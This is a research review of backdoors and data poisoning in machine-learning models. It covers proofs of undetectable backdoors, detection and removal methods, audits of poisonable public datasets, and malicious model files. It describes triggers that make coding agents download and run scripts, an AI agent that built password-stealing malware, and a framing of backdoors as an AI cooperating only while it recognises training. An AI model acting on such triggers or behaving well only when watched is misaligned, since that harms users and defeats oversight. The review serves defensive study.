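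Most of these methods were developed for classifiers, and some behaviours planted in language models have survived safety training. Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE only on images and left text for future work. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance was an unsolved scientific problem. The repairs in their programme could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a model was free of backdoors. They recommended combining safeguards, including checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and continuing to monitor models after deployment.

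## Proofs about hiding, finding and preventing backdoors

Experiments cover only the attacks and defences that someone has tried, but several groups have proved more general results. Some of these proofs show that a trainer can hide a backdoor from every practical test, and others show that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

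Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

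They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Like security proofs for encryption, these proofs rely on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proofs show that an efficient test for the backdoor would also solve that problem.

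The first construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from a tester who can do no more than send inputs and see outputs. It uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, nobody else can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check a signature with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid.

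Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model's accuracy on them stays the same. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces the signature part of an input with a valid signature of the rest. Seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone else make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker, so a tester with the weights might notice it. But no efficient algorithm could find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Trigger inversion, however well designed, would therefore fail against this backdoor.

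The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights and either cosine units (random Fourier features) or ReLU units. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random but contain a hidden pattern that the attacker can use to change the network's answer. The proof for cosine units assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for ReLU units assumes that a densely connected group hidden in a random graph is hard to find.

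This construction has two weaknesses for the attacker. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector, the key, to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after can recover it by subtracting one from the other. The key may also be of little use, because, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the cosine network without it.

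Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning would then leave a backdoor intact, although a customer might notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 proof for visible weights does not cover networks used in practice, which have many trained layers. The proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained network does not have, and it does not address the complications that arise when signals pass through several layers.

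One way around this is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Kalavasis and colleagues used it in 2024 to plant undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. But obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that, in this construction, even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

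Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that does not need obfuscation. It applies when the first layer compresses the input with a fixed random matrix, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. The backdoor is a secret vector that the trainer can add to any input to get a different input with almost the same output. An ordinary trigger, by contrast, changes the output. An attacker could use the backdoor to make the network give a harmful input almost the same output as a harmless one.

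No test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the advantage of any test is at most about √(m/n). For a thousandfold compression this is about 0.03, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The dishonest trainer chooses the random matrix so that they know such pairs in advance.

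Other recent work is closer to ordinary image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) builds the signature version for image classification, but decoding the signature adds a lot of overhead, and the backdoor is hidden only from testers who can only query the network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers pretrained classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) puts the backdoor in a network's internal features. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, these two newer approaches rely on computational hardness or on experiments with existing defences.

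### What an attacker can hide through labels alone

The attackers in these proofs build the network or choose its random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only contributes mislabelled data has less power. If training on a set of labelled examples produces a model that responds to new triggers and rarely to anything else, then the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

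Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Under the second rule, which used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

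The proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, but obtaining these is usually the hardest step. Kaneko also tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-inversion method, for backdoors that required several phrases at once. This worked with up to eight phrases, but most runs failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as happens in some attacks that use correct labels.

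### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Even without cryptography, poisoned examples are difficult to find in a training set because a trigger is simply another feature of the data, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet photographs and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network towards "cat". They also found a trigger in unaltered ImageNet data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the network answer "tennis ball", which resembles the natural Trojans that Reese and colleagues describe.

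An algorithm given only the finished dataset cannot determine whether an attacker added hats to the cat images or many of the cats happened to wear hats. Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. For example, activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples have separate features, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small.

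Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average margin on examples with a certain feature when k other examples with that feature were in the training set. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

One more picture of a rare dog breed may help a lot with that breed, while another picture with sky in it changes little. A successful trigger has to raise the margin a lot with few examples, so a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make an even better trigger.

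To apply this without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training example affected each prediction. They proved that if the trigger is strongest by a large enough amount and the estimates are accurate enough, the poisoned examples are the one group with the highest score. Finding this group exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search, usually removed the 10% of examples that scored highest, and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images for four of the eight attacks tested was:

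| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, altered images, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, otherwise unaltered images, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

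The earlier method of inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean data. It did slightly better than the strongest-feature method on six of the eight attacks, but the strongest-feature method was more consistent. The strongest-feature method's assumption failed in one test with 5% poisoning. Half of the training set still contained so many triggers that adding another poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger's estimated strength was near zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised the AUROC for identifying poisoned examples from 0.61 to 0.99.

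### Detection as a game

A defender can also wait and judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game about functions that sort inputs into two classes:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed set of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
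3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same set. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it when choosing f could start with a backdoored function and then remove the backdoor. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

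With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d of the set of functions, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. Detection is reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender uses the received function to label a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. A learning algorithm then predicts the suspect input's label from this sample. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's answer.

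The proof guarantees that, given enough repetitions, the defender wins with a probability of roughly 1 − 15dε. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, this is 99.85%. With the same d and ε = one in a thousand, the formula gives no guarantee. The VC dimension d of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a network with millions of weights the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

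This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the set of functions from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for general polynomial-size logical circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender does hardly better than guessing.

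Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives an answer at the end of each path, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k different tests receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose the backdoor changes the tree's answer on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 20 tests deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one, since otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input goes that deep less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore evaluate the tree once on each input and reject any input that goes that deep.

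Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only while it recognises signs of being in training. They noted that the analogy is imperfect because nothing makes such a system's trigger random. They therefore thought defences that examine how a model computes its answer, like the one for decision trees, might carry over to such systems better than defences that rely on learning.

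### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can neutralise even an undetectable backdoor. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The correct answers are 87 and 85. The user then asks for 87 + 85, which is 72 modulo 100. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 27 + 45 wrong.

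Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapted this to models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to linear. For an input x*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, gets the model's predictions there, and extends the line through them to x*. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, even if an attacker chose x*. If the model is badly wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of these estimates use a bad prediction, so the median of many estimates is safe.

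The number of queries does not depend on the number of input dimensions n, whereas learning a linear model from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 dimensions, the model must be accurate to δ/20,000.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for polynomials and for functions dominated by a few simple patterns, which include shallow decision trees. The defender can verify the model's average accuracy on test data without trusting the trainer. However, the true relationship between inputs and outputs must have one of these simple forms, and nobody has shown that this holds for tasks such as recognising photographs. They call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually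 work on real systems.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

A defender who controls training can get a guarantee without assuming a simple relationship. In deep partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which extends the method to networks of linked items, explains that a poisoned example can therefore affect only one part, and so only one vote.

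Suppose 100 models classify a photograph, and 61 vote for dog, 27 for cat and 12 for horse. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from dog to cat, which narrows the lead by two. After 16 such changes the vote is 45 to 43, and dog still wins. After 17 it is 44 to 44. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives the general formula, in which ties go to the class listed first. If cat comes before dog, the certified number of changed labels is

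⌊(61 − (27 + 1)) / 2⌋ = 16.

The same count applies to added or deleted examples. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part.

If the photograph contains a trigger, the certificate shows that 16 or fewer poisoned examples cannot have changed the answer. The answer could still be wrong, since models trained on clean data might also misclassify the photograph.

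The main drawback is that each model is trained on little data. In a test on cellular networks, *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the data was split into more parts. With the chosen number of parts, the attack caused fewer than 1% of the targeted errors when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but 28% of them when 40% of the data was poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few examples, so most of the models may be trained on no examples of them.

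The method is especially hard to apply to large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Certifying an answer against that many added documents requires a lead of 500 votes. That means training at least 500 separate models, each on an average of 0.2% of the data or less.

### Certificates based on noise

The defender smooths a finished model by evaluating it at many random points around the input and averaging the outputs. A small change to the input then cannot change the average much. For example, suppose a model takes one number and outputs a value between −1 and 1, and the defender averages its outputs over all inputs within 10 of the one received. Moving the input by 1 replaces 5% of the points in the average, which can change the result by at most 0.1.

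Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that averaging a model's outputs over nearby inputs removes the effect of a backdoor, even in a maliciously designed model, as long as the trigger is much smaller than the smoothing distance. The average also stays accurate overall if the true answers vary smoothly. But an attacker who knows the distance can use a larger trigger, and more smoothing makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer can also make the model wrong everywhere around a chosen input, so that the average is wrong too.

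Noise can also help to find poisoned training examples. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, look for unusually stable predictions, as STRIP does, but add noise to each image instead of blending it with others. Their method trains a network briefly on the suspect data and gives each image x the score

average over noisy copies of max over classes k of |p_k(x) − p_k(x + noise)|.

The detector flags images that score at or below a threshold, which it sets so that it would flag about 5% of a small set of clean images. The paper gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. With 100 clean images, the bound is 0.05 + 1/101, or about 6%.

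In tests with a simple patch trigger, the method caught 90.4% to 99.9% of poisoned CIFAR-10 images, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. But it also flagged 5.9% to 29.6% of clean images, often far more than the bound allows. The clean training images therefore seem to have behaved differently from the images used to set the threshold, perhaps because the network had been trained on the training images.

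The paper also states that the method is guaranteed to detect triggers above a certain size, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The formula for that size includes an upper bound on the triggered image's score. The defender cannot calculate this bound, so Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold instead. This comes close to assuming that the score is below the threshold, which the guarantee is supposed to prove.

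Adaptive attacks reduced the detection rate. With a smaller trigger and 10% of the data poisoned, the method caught 99.7% of poisoned images when all classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times as large as the smallest. Lin and colleagues do not claim that the method resists every adaptive attack.

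## Evidence from deployed systems and public training data

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from accident investigations, security scans and audits of public data. It varies in strength, so this section distinguishes four kinds of cases. In a confirmed attack, someone other than a researcher tried to exploit a real system. A demonstrated weakness is a flaw that researchers exposed without causing harm. An accident involves no attacker, and a suspicion is an allegation that public evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

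### Failures on unfamiliar inputs

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her changed between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and after each change it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The system was not designed for this situation, but its fault was an unstable label rather than a confident wrong one.

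Refusing unfamiliar inputs also has drawbacks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of an eye-disease classifier in Thai clinics. The system refused to grade poor-quality photographs. In its first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because many clinics could not darken the room. Patients whose images were rejected could face an extra trip to a specialist.

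Neither account lists overconfidence as a cause, though two cases are too few to show how often it causes failures. Researchers carried out the attacks on Mobileye's camera and Clarifai's content-moderation model as demonstrations. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no" real attacks. Spam is an exception. Reese and colleagues report that attackers have gradually adapted to get past Gmail's spam classifier, in effect poisoning its criteria for spam. These attacks do not involve a hidden trigger.

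### Who could have altered public image datasets

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on ten public datasets.

Many image datasets are too large, or too restricted by copyright, to distribute as files. Instead, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. The captions are fixed, but the owner of each website controls which images the user receives. When a domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and replace the images. The audit measured how much of each dataset was exposed to this risk. The table below gives the figures for five of the datasets, and its last two columns are lower bounds.

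| Dataset | Images | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

Control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000.

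The download figures come from domains that the researchers bought. They logged requests for the missing images and returned an error message each time, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To see whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular images, so the experiment did not test a backdoor with a reusable trigger.

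### Wikipedia and web comments

Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which permanently keep any vandalism present when a page was copied, even though editors often revert it on the live site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit records that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers did not edit any pages to test these estimates, and edit limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below them.

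For planted web comments, the 0.13% estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* combines three measurements from a 2025 web crawl. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters. The product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

Most of the loss comes from pages that have no comments. The last two figures imply that a comment already on a crawled page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. The crawler did not capture text in automated advertisements, so that text did not reach the training data.

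Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted false or biased claims survived.

### Has anyone exploited these openings?

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both owner and images since each dataset's release. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a domain speculator serving advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of about four million domains with altered images. The audit demonstrates a weakness, but its search was too limited to rule out real attacks.

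*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art website ArtStation after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Artists uploaded images reading "NoAI" to taint the training data of future models. The attempt is well documented, but the artists used a public slogan, which is very different from a secret backdoor trigger.

After the audit, the maintainers of six datasets published each image's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Anyone who uses the check can discard images that have changed since the maintainer recorded their hashes, but it offers no protection against images that were already poisoned by then.

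Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60% of the available images. This may explain why some maintainers are reluctant to use hashes. Three datasets released in 2023 came without them.

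For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that editors could correct vandalism first. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness.

### Malicious code in model files

News reports of "poisoned" or "backdoored" models often describe ordinary malware. Some common formats for saving a network can contain code that runs when a user loads the file, and an attacker can add such code without changing what the network has learned. Microsoft treats this as a separate problem from model poisoning and recommends conventional malware scanning as the first defence. A learned backdoor contains no such code, because it consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the network.

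Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, searched for malicious code by running models in isolation and recording how they used the operating system. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between March and May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They described two as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine and had 108 downloads in three days. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out. By August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they also described as real-world malware.

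Raw scanner alerts are an unreliable measure of the number of attacks. Existing scanners raised 565 alerts on 10,000 of these models, and manual inspection confirmed only eight. Ali and Case's own system found only five of the eight. It would also be unlikely to detect a learned backdoor that only changes a label, since producing a wrong label requires no unusual use of the operating system.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads in total. Ali and Case found far more in a much smaller collection, so the two scans must have had different targets, and neither count measures how common malicious models are.

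ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that in two of the five models, a program for controlling Windows computers was stored after the weights in the model file. On 26 November, the attacker changed the chat template, a small script applied to every prompt, so that the model's replies began with a command to unpack and run the program. Earlier downloads contained the malware but not this command, so "victims" in Düzgün's title probably overstates the number of infected machines.

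The other three models more closely resembled backdoored models. Whenever a user typed "What is", they gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script. The phrase acted as a trigger, but the rule was in the template, where a person could read and replace it without changing the weights. All five uploads count as confirmed attacks through model files, but none is evidence of a learned backdoor.

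Two other cases fit the same pattern. In 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code, which heise online said looked like a proof of concept. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found that a supposed language model was actually a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built the program, which ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after upload. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

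### No confirmed backdoor in the weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attacker planting a learned backdoor in a deployed model. In January, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild. Their programme had also run its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They warned that this did not guarantee safety, and the detectors' errors in laboratory tests support that warning.

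The best-known cases are demonstrations. In PoisonGPT, researchers published a tampered language model under a name easily mistaken for that of a legitimate supplier. Reports from 2026 continue the pattern:

- Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes Lazarus, a way to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. It alters the model slightly and needs no retraining.
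- Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, show how poisoned datasets and model files could lead coding agents to run malicious code.
- *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that a researcher planted a backdoor in an openly available model for less than $100.

These demonstrations show that the attack is cheap and feasible, but not that criminals or governments use it.

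Reese and colleagues cite news reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by changing code without permission. This incident is harder to assess because, as they note, little information is available. It is best treated as suspected insider sabotage, and they do not mention a trigger.

### What the lack of known cases can tell us

A backdoor is designed to go unnoticed. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains that an effective trigger must be rare in normal use, so that it does not affect the model's ordinary work or raise suspicion. If the trigger causes a mistake, the model's owner may take it for an ordinary error. Victims of sabotage may also be reluctant to publicise it, and attackers have little reason to, so the most successful operations may never become known.

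A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are n backdoors in use, and each independently has a probability d of becoming publicly known. The chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

With 50 backdoors and d = 1%, the probability of silence is 61%, so silence would be unsurprising. With d = 20%, it is about one in 70,000, so silence would be strong evidence against there being as many as 50. Nobody has a reliable estimate of d for learned backdoors, but it is probably low, since few organisations inspect their models for them and the available tests are imperfect.

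The same formula shows that the lack of known cases can only lower an estimate of how many backdoors exist, even if very slightly. If none exist, the chance of hearing about none is 100%, and no other number could make it higher. Attackers may also have easier options. Malware in a model file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the file, whereas a learned backdoor is useless until the model is in use and someone presents the trigger.

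### What official guidance asks of organisations

The main US reference is the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST describes as voluntary guidance. It pairs types of attack with countermeasures and discusses the countermeasures' limits. Venafi's *AI Under Fire*, a security vendor's summary of an earlier edition, lists three measures against poisoning: cleaning the training data, clustering it to find suspicious groups, and keeping evidence showing where the data came from and that nobody has altered it.

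Reese and colleagues want provenance checks, input filtering and monitoring, as well as a dedicated team or certification body to attack models before they enter critical systems. To limit sabotage by insiders, they point to systems that give staff access only to what their jobs require and regularly reset the computing environment, which would erase unauthorised changes.

A provenance record lists the data, code and earlier models used to build a model, so that an organisation can find every affected model if one source turns out to be poisoned. A digital signature shows who released a model file and that it has not changed since. It would expose an impostor using a trusted supplier's name, provided that the customer checks it. But a signed model can still contain a backdoor, either because the trainer put it there or because the training data was poisoned without the trainer's knowledge.

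Data checks can catch crude poisoning, but checks that cluster examples by their features fail when poisoned and clean examples have similar features. An advantage of input monitoring is that it runs when an attacker must present the trigger. Saving suspicious inputs and the model's answers could also help investigators tell an attack from an ordinary mistake after an unexplained failure.
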